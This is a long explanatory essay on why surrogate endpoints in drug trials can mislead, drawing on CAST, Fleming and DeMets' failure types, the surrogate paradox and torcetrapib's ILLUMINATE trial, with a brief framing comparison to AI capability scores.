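# Why the surrogate endpoints of torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab failed, and what AI capability scores leave out

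## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why do drug trials use one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. That outcome, called the clinical outcome, is how the patient feels, functions or survives, including whether she has a stroke, loses her sight or dies. High blood pressure predicts strokes, for example, so a trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes to happen.

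*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) takes its definition from Robert Temple, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Temple defines a surrogate as "a laboratory measurement or a physical sign" used in place of an endpoint that matters directly to the patient, such as survival or relief from symptoms. He adds that changes in the surrogate are "expected to reflect" changes in the clinical outcome. Most of the trouble with surrogates arises because this expectation is a prediction that can be wrong.

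Surrogate endpoints failed, in different ways, for three well-known drugs. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol that high-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood. Cardiologists had reason to hope this would help because people with more HDL cholesterol have less cardiovascular disease (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*). Rosiglitazone, a diabetes pill, lowered HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which tracks average blood glucose over about three months. Doctors trusted HbA1c because high glucose defines diabetes and patients with higher readings have more complications of the disease. Bevacizumab, an antibody against cancer, lengthened progression-free survival (PFS), the time from entering a trial until the tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Oncologists trusted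 PFS because a growing tumour is usually what kills, and growth shows up sooner than death. All three drugs improved the surrogate, but deaths or serious harms did not fall, and in some cases rose.

The same question applies to AI, because developers and regulators judge AI systems largely by their scores on capability tests. Those scores stand in for effects in the world, and someone has to check whether a higher score predicts a better effect.

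### What a substitute buys

Drug trials use surrogate endpoints mostly because the outcomes that matter most are often rare and slow to appear, so detecting a drug's effect on them takes a large, long trial. Suppose 3 in 100 untreated people will die during a trial and a drug halves that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers need about 1,500 people in each group. If they instead count an earlier sign that appears in 30 in 100 untreated people, and the drug halves that too, they need only about 120 in each group, and the trial will probably finish years earlier.

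Fleming and DeMets describe a real example of this trade-off. Researchers were testing whether finasteride, a prostate drug, could prevent prostate cancer. A trial that counted symptomatic disease or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men. Counting cancers found by biopsy within seven years cut that number to a third. Biopsies allowed a smaller trial because they also find cancers that cause no symptoms, but many of those cancers are harmless. About 30 per cent of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and fewer than 3 per cent develop a fatal one, so a drug could remove many harmless cancers from the biopsy count without preventing any deaths.

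Surrogates are sometimes justified. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* uses blood pressure as its main example. Many trials, with many different drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) lowers the risk of stroke, so a new trial can be smaller and quicker if it measures blood pressure instead of strokes. The agency also accepts surrogates where waiting for the clinical outcome would be unethical. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45 per cent of its new drug approvals on a surrogate.

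Regulators distinguish between surrogates by the evidence behind them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a "validated" surrogate as one with a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A company can win ordinary marketing approval on a validated surrogate without ever showing the benefit directly. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but not enough trial data to be validated. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval on one of these, and it has required companies to run confirmatory trials afterwards. Accelerated approval makes sense for people who may not live long enough to see a slower trial finish, but it means that some of them take a drug before anyone knows whether it helps.

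The three measurements have fared differently with the agency. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists HbA1c as grounds for ordinary approval in type 2 diabetes, and PFS as grounds for accelerated or ordinary approval in breast cancer and many other tumours, depending on the context. For high cholesterol in adults it lists LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, and not HDL. (The agency drops surrogates that it no longer accepts, so the absence of HDL does not reveal what it thought twenty years ago.)

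Few people object to surrogates in early trials. Fleming and DeMets recommend them for phase 2, when researchers want to know whether a drug has any biological effect and whether it deserves a large trial. They object to using a surrogate as the main endpoint in phase 3, the definitive stage, except in the rare cases where researchers have already rigorously validated it.

### A correlate is not yet a surrogate

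Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". People with more of some marker may have fewer heart attacks, but the marker is a valid surrogate in a drug trial only if raising it with the drug reduces heart attacks by a corresponding amount. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that people often take tumour shrinkage to be a valid surrogate for survival simply because cancer patients whose tumours shrink on treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not. But the patients who respond may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being fitter or having a slower disease, and would perhaps have lived longer whatever they took.

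In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate endpoint. The surrogate must correlate with the clinical outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's entire net effect on that outcome. Researchers can usually verify the correlation. The second criterion is much harder to verify, because a drug may affect the patient in ways the surrogate does not measure.

The classic demonstration is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with these beats have almost four times the risk of cardiac death, especially sudden death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppress the beats very effectively, and the FDA approved them for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Nobody had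 yet run a trial of whether suppressing the beats saved lives. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took the drugs.

CAST enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while wearing a portable heart monitor. The design favored the drugs, because only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, and who had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint, went on to the main comparison. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives their number as 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients.

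Those patients then received, at random, either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. This randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in age, heart damage, habits and everything else, including things no one thought to measure, so a later difference between them comes from either the drug or luck. It removes the problem with comparing tumour responders with non-responders.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early because too many people were dying on the drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden death, but according to Fleming and DeMets, the final count of sudden deaths was 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

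The disputes over the three later drugs are partly about how to express a result like this one. The risk of death was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, a risk ratio of about 2.4. (DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs "tripled" the death rate, which is a little strong for the final figures.) The absolute difference was 4.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The ratio alone doesn't show how many people are harmed, because doubling the risk of a rare event harms fewer people than doubling the risk of a common one.

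An odds ratio compares odds instead of risks. The odds of death are the number who died divided by the number who did not. Here the odds are 63/692 in one group and 26/717 in the other, so the odds ratio is about 2.5. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when events are uncommon, but they differ more as events become common. For example, risks of 60 and 40 per cent give a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25. Analysts who pool many small trials often report odds ratios.

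A hazard ratio is the rate at which events occur in the treated group over the course of a trial, divided by the rate in the control group, with each patient counted only for as long as the researchers followed them. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.25 means the event rate was 25 per cent higher on the drug, and 0.8 means it was 20 per cent lower. Large trials of heart and cancer drugs mostly report this figure because patients join at different dates and some drop out.

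Each of these ratios is an estimate from a limited number of people, and a confidence interval shows how far luck might have moved it. In CAST's preliminary data the risk ratio for death was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. In practice, values between 1.6 and 4.5 fit the data reasonably well and values far outside that range do not. Since a ratio of 1, meaning no effect, lies outside the interval, luck is a poor explanation for the extra deaths. An interval from 0.9 to 1.4 would be compatible with a small benefit, no effect, or a harm large enough to matter to a doctor.

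Fleming and DeMets say they can only speculate about why the drugs killed people, as with their other examples, though they sort the possible explanations into four causal diagrams. The extra beats may be more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not repair the heart. The drugs may also have done some separate harm. The CAST investigators concluded that patients with few or no symptoms after a heart attack should not take encainide or flecainide, but left open whether this applied to other patients.

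There is some evidence of a milder but more general problem than the one in CAST. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main endpoint showed treatment effects more than 40 per cent larger than trials that measured what patients care about. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.46, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 2.04, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. Researchers choose surrogates partly because they respond readily, so a larger effect on a surrogate isn't in itself a mistake, but reading it as the size of the benefit to patients is. The paper also cites a review of 626 trials from 2005 and 2006, in which 107 had a surrogate as the main endpoint and only a third of those reports discussed whether it was valid.

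### Off-target, on-target, and the surrogate itself

"Side effects" is an incomplete explanation when a drug improves its surrogate endpoint but patients do no better, or do worse. The term covers two quite different possibilities and leaves out a third.

Most drugs work by acting on a particular molecule in the body, their target. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* defines an off-target effect as one that comes from the drug acting on a molecule other than the one that produces the benefit. Astemizole, an antihistamine for hay fever, was meant to block the H1 receptor, through which histamine causes sneezing and itching. It also blocks hERG, a potassium channel that the heart needs to reset between beats, and this can set off a fatal arrhythmia. *In Silico target fishing* includes astemizole among nine approved drugs that left the market for this reason. Relieving hay fever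 doesn't require blocking hERG, so a chemist could hope to make a molecule that blocks H1 but not hERG.

An on-target side effect occurs when a drug acts on its intended molecule in a tissue or process other than the one being treated. Low-dose aspirin permanently disables an enzyme, COX-1, in platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots. This prevents heart attacks by making clots in the arteries rarer. But platelets also stop small stomach sores from bleeding, and daily doses of 75 to 100 mg roughly double the risk of bleeding from the upper gut, largely through this same action on platelets, according to *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer*. Higher doses also weaken the stomach's protective lining by blocking COX-1 there. Making the drug more selective for COX-1 would not help, because blocking COX-1 also causes the bleeding.

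*Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* points out that drugs that share a target tend to share their on-target harms, whereas off-target harms tend to belong to one particular drug. For example, cancer drugs that inhibit the growth-signal receptor EGFR commonly cause a skin rash. One of them, osimertinib, can also damage the heart, but another, gefitinib, has not shown that effect. Comparing drugs that hit the same target can therefore help show whether a harm comes from the target or from one drug, though the test is imperfect because the drugs can also differ in dose and strength.

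Either kind of harm can reach the patient by an unmeasured pathway, a route from drug to outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. In their diagram, DeMets and colleagues label everything that takes such a route "off-target effects". The loose label matters little for their purpose of asking whether a surrogate captures everything a drug does. But it obscures the difference between the two kinds of harm, which one needs to know to judge whether a better-made drug would have been safe.

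The remaining possibility is that the problem is the surrogate itself. If a drug moves the measurement in the right direction, has no other effects, and still leaves patients no better off, then changing that measurement doesn't help them, or helps too little to notice. The marker may accompany the disease without causing it, or cause only a small part of it, so designing a better drug to change the same marker would not solve the problem.

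Torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab differ in whether the problem was a harmful side effect or a poor surrogate, though a drug can have both. Classifying each one requires separate evidence on which molecule caused the harm and on whether changing HDL cholesterol, HbA1c or tumour growth in itself benefits patients.

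## In what ways can a surrogate mislead?

Fleming and DeMets say a surrogate has the best chance of being valid when the disease harms the patient by a single causal path, the surrogate lies on that path, and the treatment affects the patient only by changing the surrogate. If a virus did all its damage by destroying one kind of blood cell, and a drug only protected those cells, counting the cells would be a good way to judge the drug. The four causal diagrams in their paper, A to D, each depart from this ideal case in a different way.

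### Four types of failure

In type A, the surrogate is not on the disease's causal path. The disease changes the surrogate and separately causes the clinical outcome, so the two are correlated, but changing the surrogate does not help the patient. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises a talk in which Fleming gave an example. HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that the immune system relies on, and pregnant women with HIV are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies if their CD4 counts are higher. According to Fleming, giving these women interleukin-2 late in pregnancy raises the count but has no effect on transmission. A marker like this can still help doctors diagnose a disease or judge how far it has progressed, because those uses require only correlation.

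In type B, the disease has several causal paths and the treatment affects only the one that passes through the surrogate. The patient benefits, but less than the surrogate suggests. Cancer drugs may provide examples. One analysis pooled almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer who took the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, either alone or with leucovorin, which strengthens its effect. Tumours shrank by at least half in 23 per cent of patients on the combination and 11 per cent of those on fluorouracil alone, but survival was nearly identical (a relative risk of 0.97). Perhaps the combination shrank the tumours that doctors could measure without stopping the cancer elsewhere.

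Fleming and DeMets suggest other explanations for this result. Few tumours disappeared completely, some responses may not have lasted, and the drugs' toxicity may have shortened some lives. Partial or brief shrinkage would be a problem even if tumour size were on the only causal path to survival, because a drug can change a surrogate too little or too briefly to affect the outcome.

CD4 counts also misled researchers testing drugs against HIV itself. The Concorde trial enrolled 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Some started zidovudine, an early antiviral drug, immediately, and the others waited until they had symptoms. Over three years, CD4 counts fell more slowly in the people who started immediately, with an average difference of 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre. But 175 of them developed AIDS or a related condition or died, compared with 171 of those who waited. There were 95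 deaths among those who started immediately and 76 among those who waited. That difference could be due to chance, but immediate treatment did not produce the benefit that researchers would have expected from the CD4 counts.

Fleming reviewed 16 large trials of HIV drugs. The CD4 count improved significantly in 13 of them, but only 7 of those 13 showed less progression to AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets compare this accuracy to tossing a coin.

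In type C, the treatment acts by a route that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect, so researchers may discard a good drug. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, often life-threatening infections because some of their immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers hoped that interferon-gamma, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, would make the cells produce more superoxide, which kills bacteria. They first planned to measure superoxide and bacterial killing and to give the control group a placebo only briefly, because they did not want to give half the children three placebo injections a week for a long period.

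Researchers testing interferon-gamma for chronic granulomatous disease first planned a short trial that would measure two surrogates, superoxide production and bacterial killing. Before the trial began, they decided to count serious infections over a longer period instead. Interferon-gamma reduced the rate of serious infections by 70 per cent, with no detectable change in either surrogate. Fleming speculated that it might increase bacterial killing by an amount too small to detect, or help antibiotics get into cells. The shorter trial would probably have led the researchers to abandon a treatment that works.

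In types A and B a drug may be useless or disappointing, but in type D it can be harmful, because it affects the clinical outcome by a mechanism independent of the disease. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors used it widely against osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women who already had spinal fractures took either fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride increased the mineral density of the lower spine by 35 per cent. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 136 and 24 on placebo. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A density scan would not detect the brittleness because it measures only how much mineral a bone contains.

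Type D doesn't depend on which molecule the drug acts on, so it includes both off-target effects and on-target side effects.

In a table, Fleming and DeMets rate each diagram as plausible or very likely for ten groups of treatments. They call these ratings speculation because nobody fully understands the disease or the drug, even in retrospect, and they give most of the treatments at least two diagrams. Still, they think type D is usually the most plausible explanation, and they call it "insidious" because researchers often neither expect nor recognise the extra mechanism. Their examples support the claim that surrogates fail in many areas of medicine. But they chose the examples largely because the surrogate had failed, so the list doesn't show how often surrogates fail in general.

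### Adding up the routes

All four types fit into a simple sum:

$$\text{effect on outcome} = (\text{change in surrogate} \times \text{effect of surrogate on outcome}) + \text{effect by other routes}$$

Suppose a drug raises some marker by 10 units, and each unit prevents 0.2 heart attacks per 100 patients. The drug then prevents 2 heart attacks per 100 patients through the marker. If it also makes blood clot more easily, and this causes 3 heart attacks per 100 patients, the net result is 1 extra heart attack per 100 patients, even though raising the marker helped.

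In type A, the surrogate has no effect on the outcome, so changing it achieves nothing. In type B, the surrogate has a real effect on the outcome, but a small one compared with everything else the disease does. In type C, the treatment barely changes the surrogate and helps patients by another route. In type D, the treatment harms patients by another route.

Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomised trials of ways to lower cholesterol, including diets, hormones and several drugs. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. These percentages imply that about 70 of every 100 deaths in the control groups were from coronary heart disease, so for every 100 deaths in those groups, the treatments prevented about 6 and added about 7. The average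 mixes very different treatments, so it doesn't describe any one of them. Soon afterwards, a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, reduced cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent. Any harm that simvastatin did by other routes was evidently much smaller than its benefit.

The effect of the surrogate on the outcome is the hardest of these quantities to learn, because it means the effect of *changing* the surrogate, which can differ greatly from the correlation among patients. Fleming's talk included a trial of Epogen, a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells, in people with kidney failure. Patients whose haematocrit (the share of the blood's volume that red cells occupy) was 10 points higher had a 30 per cent lower risk of death. A high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose and was therefore expected to cut deaths by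 at least 25 per cent, but deaths rose by 30 per cent.

Fleming attributes the extra deaths to off-target effects, probably including blood clots. Healthier patients may also have had higher haematocrits to begin with, in which case raising the haematocrit of sicker patients would never have brought the full reduction in deaths.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice's second criterion, which goes beyond correlation, is that the surrogate captures the treatment's entire net effect on the clinical outcome. In symbols, with $T$ for the true clinical outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $Z$ for the treatment group, it is

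$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

If a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect, then once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment she received doesn't help you predict how she will do. For example, if CD4 count captures everything an HIV drug does, then among trial patients whose count is 400 after a year, those on the drug and those on placebo should be equally likely to develop AIDS from then on.

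A surrogate can fail this test even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome in each group. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) explains this with two lines on a graph, one for each group. For example, suppose every colorectal cancer starts as an adenoma, a small growth in the bowel. Of 100 people on placebo, 40 have adenomas and a tenth of those become cancers, which makes 4. Of 100 people on a drug, 30 have adenomas but a fifth of those become cancers, which makes 6. Cancers are strictly proportional to adenomas within each group, but the drug has reduced adenomas and increased cancers. This could happen if the drug removed harmless adenomas and made some of the others more dangerous.

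Something like this may have happened with finasteride. In the prevention trial, men on the drug had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but more high-grade cancers, which are more likely to kill. The high-grade figure is hard to interpret, though. Fleming and DeMets had warned years earlier that finasteride would shrink the prostate and change its texture, which could affect the accuracy of biopsies.

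The second criterion is hard to verify. Researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical outcome, and they have to show that no difference in clinical outcome remains between the groups once the surrogate is taken into account. A small trial will often find no significant difference simply because it is small. Fleming and DeMets say that validation usually takes a meta-analysis, which combines many trials, because a typical phase 3 trial has too few patients.

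Even a large body of data shows only a drug's net effect. Fleming gives the example of a diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent, exactly as its effect on HbA1c predicts. The drug might still have an extra benefit by one route and an equal harm by another. The criterion would hold in that trial but might fail in patients who are more vulnerable to the harm.

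Comparing patients who have the same surrogate value also undoes part of the randomisation. The drug may have raised some patients' values to a level that healthier patients reached on placebo, so the two groups are no longer alike. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* similarly notes that meeting Prentice's criteria does not prove a causal link, because something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome.

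A surrogate that predicts outcomes for one drug may not predict them for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* suggests that the hormones make blood in the coronary arteries more likely to clot.

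### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment makes patients worse off. The paper showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria other statisticians had proposed, including a "strong" surrogate, through which the treatment's whole effect passes.

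A surrogate can mislead when a drug does harm by another route and, less obviously, when it does not. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a marker protects 20 from death and makes no difference to the other 80. The drug affects only the marker.

| Patients | Have the marker without the drug | Have the marker with the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
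| 30 whom the marker does not help | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 whom the marker protects | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 whose marker the drug does not change | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Of 100 patients, the drug gives the marker to 30 whom the marker does not help and removes it from 20 whom the marker protects. The share of patients with the marker rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but deaths rise from 10 to 30. The formula for adding up the routes predicts 2 fewer deaths, because the marker becomes more common by 10 percentage points and reduces the risk of death by 20 percentage points on average (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). Multiplying these two averages is reliable only if the people whose marker improves benefit from it about as much as everyone else.

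A real drug is unlikely to produce such an extreme mismatch, but a much milder one can still make a surrogate misleading. For example, a drug might mostly change the marker in people who were at little risk anyway.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described the ways a surrogate paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions he proposed asking about any surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are associated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcomes it affects? Researchers can be more confident in a surrogate if the answer to all three is "probably not". But they answer from what they already know about the biology, so their answers can't account for a mechanism nobody has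 thought of.

A treatment can also improve a patient's surrogate while harming that patient, even if this does not happen on average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) finds that most existing criteria for a good surrogate cannot rule this out.

### Can earlier data rule the paradox out?

The diagrams classify a failure after an outcome trial has revealed it. They don't predict which one will fit a new drug, because that depends on mechanisms researchers may not know about. Before CAST, a cardiologist could have drawn all four diagrams for encainide but would have had no way to choose between them. Statisticians have therefore looked for conditions they can check in data.

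*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude a surrogate paradox, if higher values of both the surrogate and the outcome are better:

- within each group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes;
- the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that for any value you name, at least as many treated patients as control patients exceed it;
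- at every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as control patients.

If the control group's surrogate values were raised to match the treated group's, its expected outcome would improve or stay the same, by the first two conditions. If the control patients' outcomes at each surrogate value were then replaced with those of treated patients who have the same value, the expected outcome would again improve or stay the same, by the third condition. After both changes, the expected outcome equals the treated group's, so the treatment cannot have done harm on average.

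The example of 100 patients satisfies the first two conditions and fails the third. Among patients without the marker, 10 of 80 (12.5 per cent) die without the drug and 30 of 70 (43 per cent) die with it. The drug does no harm by a separate route, but it changes which patients lack the marker. A trial that recorded deaths would expose the problem, but it would also show the extra deaths directly.

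For this reason, researchers want to check the conditions in an old trial and rely on them in a new one that measures only the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) identifies two problems with this. A surrogate can violate the conditions without any paradox, because they are sufficient to rule it out but not necessary. The conditions also protect patients in the new trial only if the surrogate and outcome are related in the same way in both trials, which is unlikely to be exactly true. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025), which depends on a similar assumption, states that "these are strong untestable assumptions".

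*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) derives a test that rules out the surrogate paradox for any surrogate that passes. If a surrogate fails, exactly the same data could always have come from a situation in which the paradox occurs. So, under the paper's assumptions, no better test of the same data is possible.

Hsiao and colleagues ask instead how different the new trial would have to be for the treatment to do harm. They estimate, from the old trial, a curve for each group that relates the surrogate to the outcome. They then generate hundreds of altered curves that lie fairly close to the originals, apply them to the surrogate values in the new trial, and calculate the treatment effect each time. The share of these simulations in which the treatment does harm is their "resilience probability". (The name is confusing, because a *low* probability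 means that the conclusion is resilient.)

One test of the method used two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. The older trial had 830 patients, and the new one had 352 and had recorded only CD4 counts. The estimated probability of a paradox was 1.4 per cent, with a standard error about as large as the estimate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the amount of virus in the blood is itself a surrogate for illness and death, so the result is weak evidence about whether the third drug helped patients live longer or stay well.

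The answer also depends on how far the researchers allow the curves to move. Hsiao and colleagues set this limit by hand, and when they allowed much larger departures, their analysis no longer indicated a low risk. Two papers from 2026 develop related approaches. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* uses altered curves when there are several earlier trials. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* checks whether a surrogate stays aligned with individual patients' treatment effects across a specified range of possible populations.

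In each case someone has to estimate how different the new situation might be. That is reasonable when a new trial tests a similar drug in similar patients. It is much harder when the drug is the first of its kind, because earlier trials contain no information about harms that only the new drug causes.

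## How did torcetrapib raise HDL cholesterol and also raise deaths?

Pfizer designed torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol by blocking a blood protein called CETP, and it did. The drug also made the adrenal glands release more aldosterone, a hormone that can raise blood pressure, and there is good evidence that this effect was unrelated to CETP. It is less clear whether the hormone effect explains all of the extra deaths. Torcetrapib was the first drug of its kind to reach a large outcome trial, so Pfizer had no earlier one to learn from.

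### How blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein. LDL particles carry it to the tissues and can leave it in artery walls. HDL particles collect excess cholesterol from the tissues, including artery walls, and much of it eventually returns to the liver for disposal, a process called reverse cholesterol transport.

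Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP). According to *Genetics of Cholesterol-Related Genes in Metabolic Syndrome*, the liver and fat tissue make CETP and release it into the blood, where it attaches to HDL. It moves cholesteryl esters, the form in which HDL stores most of its cholesterol, from HDL to LDL and to VLDL, a fat-rich particle that can later become LDL. Triglycerides, the ordinary fats, move the other way. When a drug blocks CETP, the cholesteryl esters stay in the HDL particles, which grow larger, and LDL receives less cholesterol. A blood test then shows higher HDL and lower LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib binds to CETP in a way that leaves it stuck to HDL, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. In an early study of healthy volunteers, the drug raised HDL cholesterol by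 up to 90 per cent.

The idea of blocking CETP came from genetics. Some people in Japan have extremely high HDL cholesterol because they inherit a deficiency of CETP, as Rader (2007) recounts in *Illuminating HDL*. The developers were further encouraged when rabbits given CETP inhibitors developed less atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries. But the Japanese families showed only that a lack of CETP raises HDL cholesterol, not that it protects people from heart attacks. In 2007 Rader was still calling for a systematic study of how people without working CETP fare.

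### The ILLUMINATE trial

Pfizer tested the drug's effect on clinical outcomes in the ILLUMINATE trial, reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007). It enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. For 4 to 10 weeks, the investigators used lifestyle advice and, where needed, the statin atorvastatin to bring each patient's LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL. They then randomly assigned patients to 60 mg of torcetrapib a day or a placebo. Everyone continued with atorvastatin, so the trial tested whether torcetrapib added anything to good statin treatment. The main outcome was a major cardiovascular event, meaning death from coronary heart disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack).

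The investigators planned to follow patients for about four and a half years. An independent safety board reviewed the deaths every month, and on 1 December 2006 it counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 on placebo, according to the Pink Sheet (2006), a trade publication. Pfizer ended the trial and the drug's development the next day. Half the patients had been in the trial for less than 550 days.

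The laboratory results, event rates and deaths below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), except the cancer and infection deaths, which come from Rader.

| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL cholesterol at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dL | +0.5 mg/dL |
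| Change in LDL cholesterol at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dL | +0.9 mg/dL |
| Change in systolic pressure at 12 months | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Patients who died | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Other deaths | 40 | 20 |
| Cancer deaths (among the other deaths) | 24 | 14 |
| Infection deaths (among the other deaths) | 9 | 0 |

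HDL cholesterol rose by 72.1 per cent on torcetrapib and LDL cholesterol fell by 24.9 per cent. The drug also raised the risk of major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and of death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.58, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Over roughly eighteen months, it caused about one extra event for every 80 patients and one extra death for every 250.

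So torcetrapib improved even LDL cholesterol, the surrogate that the FDA does accept, and patients still did worse.

Systolic pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg in the torcetrapib group and by 0.9 in the other group, so the drug's effect was about 4.5. (Some papers give 5.4 as the difference between the groups, which slightly overstates it.) The endocrinologist Funder (2009) reports in *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* that at 12 months, sodium averaged 0.61 mEq/L higher on torcetrapib, bicarbonate 0.35 higher and potassium 0.14 lower. Together, these small changes are what doctors see when the body has too much aldosterone. The investigators tested leftover blood samples and found that aldosterone was higher in the torcetrapib group. They did not have samples from everyone, and Funder thinks the size of the difference can't be worked out reliably.

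### From the adrenal glands to the blood vessels

The adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys, make aldosterone and cortisol. Normally a hormone called angiotensin II stimulates them to release aldosterone when blood pressure falls. Torcetrapib seems to produce a similar response without that signal:

1. Torcetrapib raises the amount of calcium inside adrenal cells, which is also how angiotensin II activates them.
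2. The cells switch on two genes, CYP11B2 and CYP11B1. The first makes the enzyme that completes aldosterone, and the second makes the enzyme that completes cortisol.
3. The glands release more of both hormones.
4. Aldosterone makes the kidneys keep sodium and excrete potassium and acid. Sodium and bicarbonate in the blood rise, and potassium falls.
5. Water follows the sodium, the volume of blood increases, and blood pressure tends to rise.

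Most of the evidence for the first three steps comes from human adrenal tumour cells grown in dishes. Funder reports that torcetrapib made these cells release as much aldosterone and cortisol over one to two days as angiotensin II did. Angiotensin II also switched on seven of the ten genes that torcetrapib switched on most strongly. The effect of angiotensin II on the enzyme genes soon faded, but torcetrapib's lasted, which is worrying in a drug that people would take every day for years.

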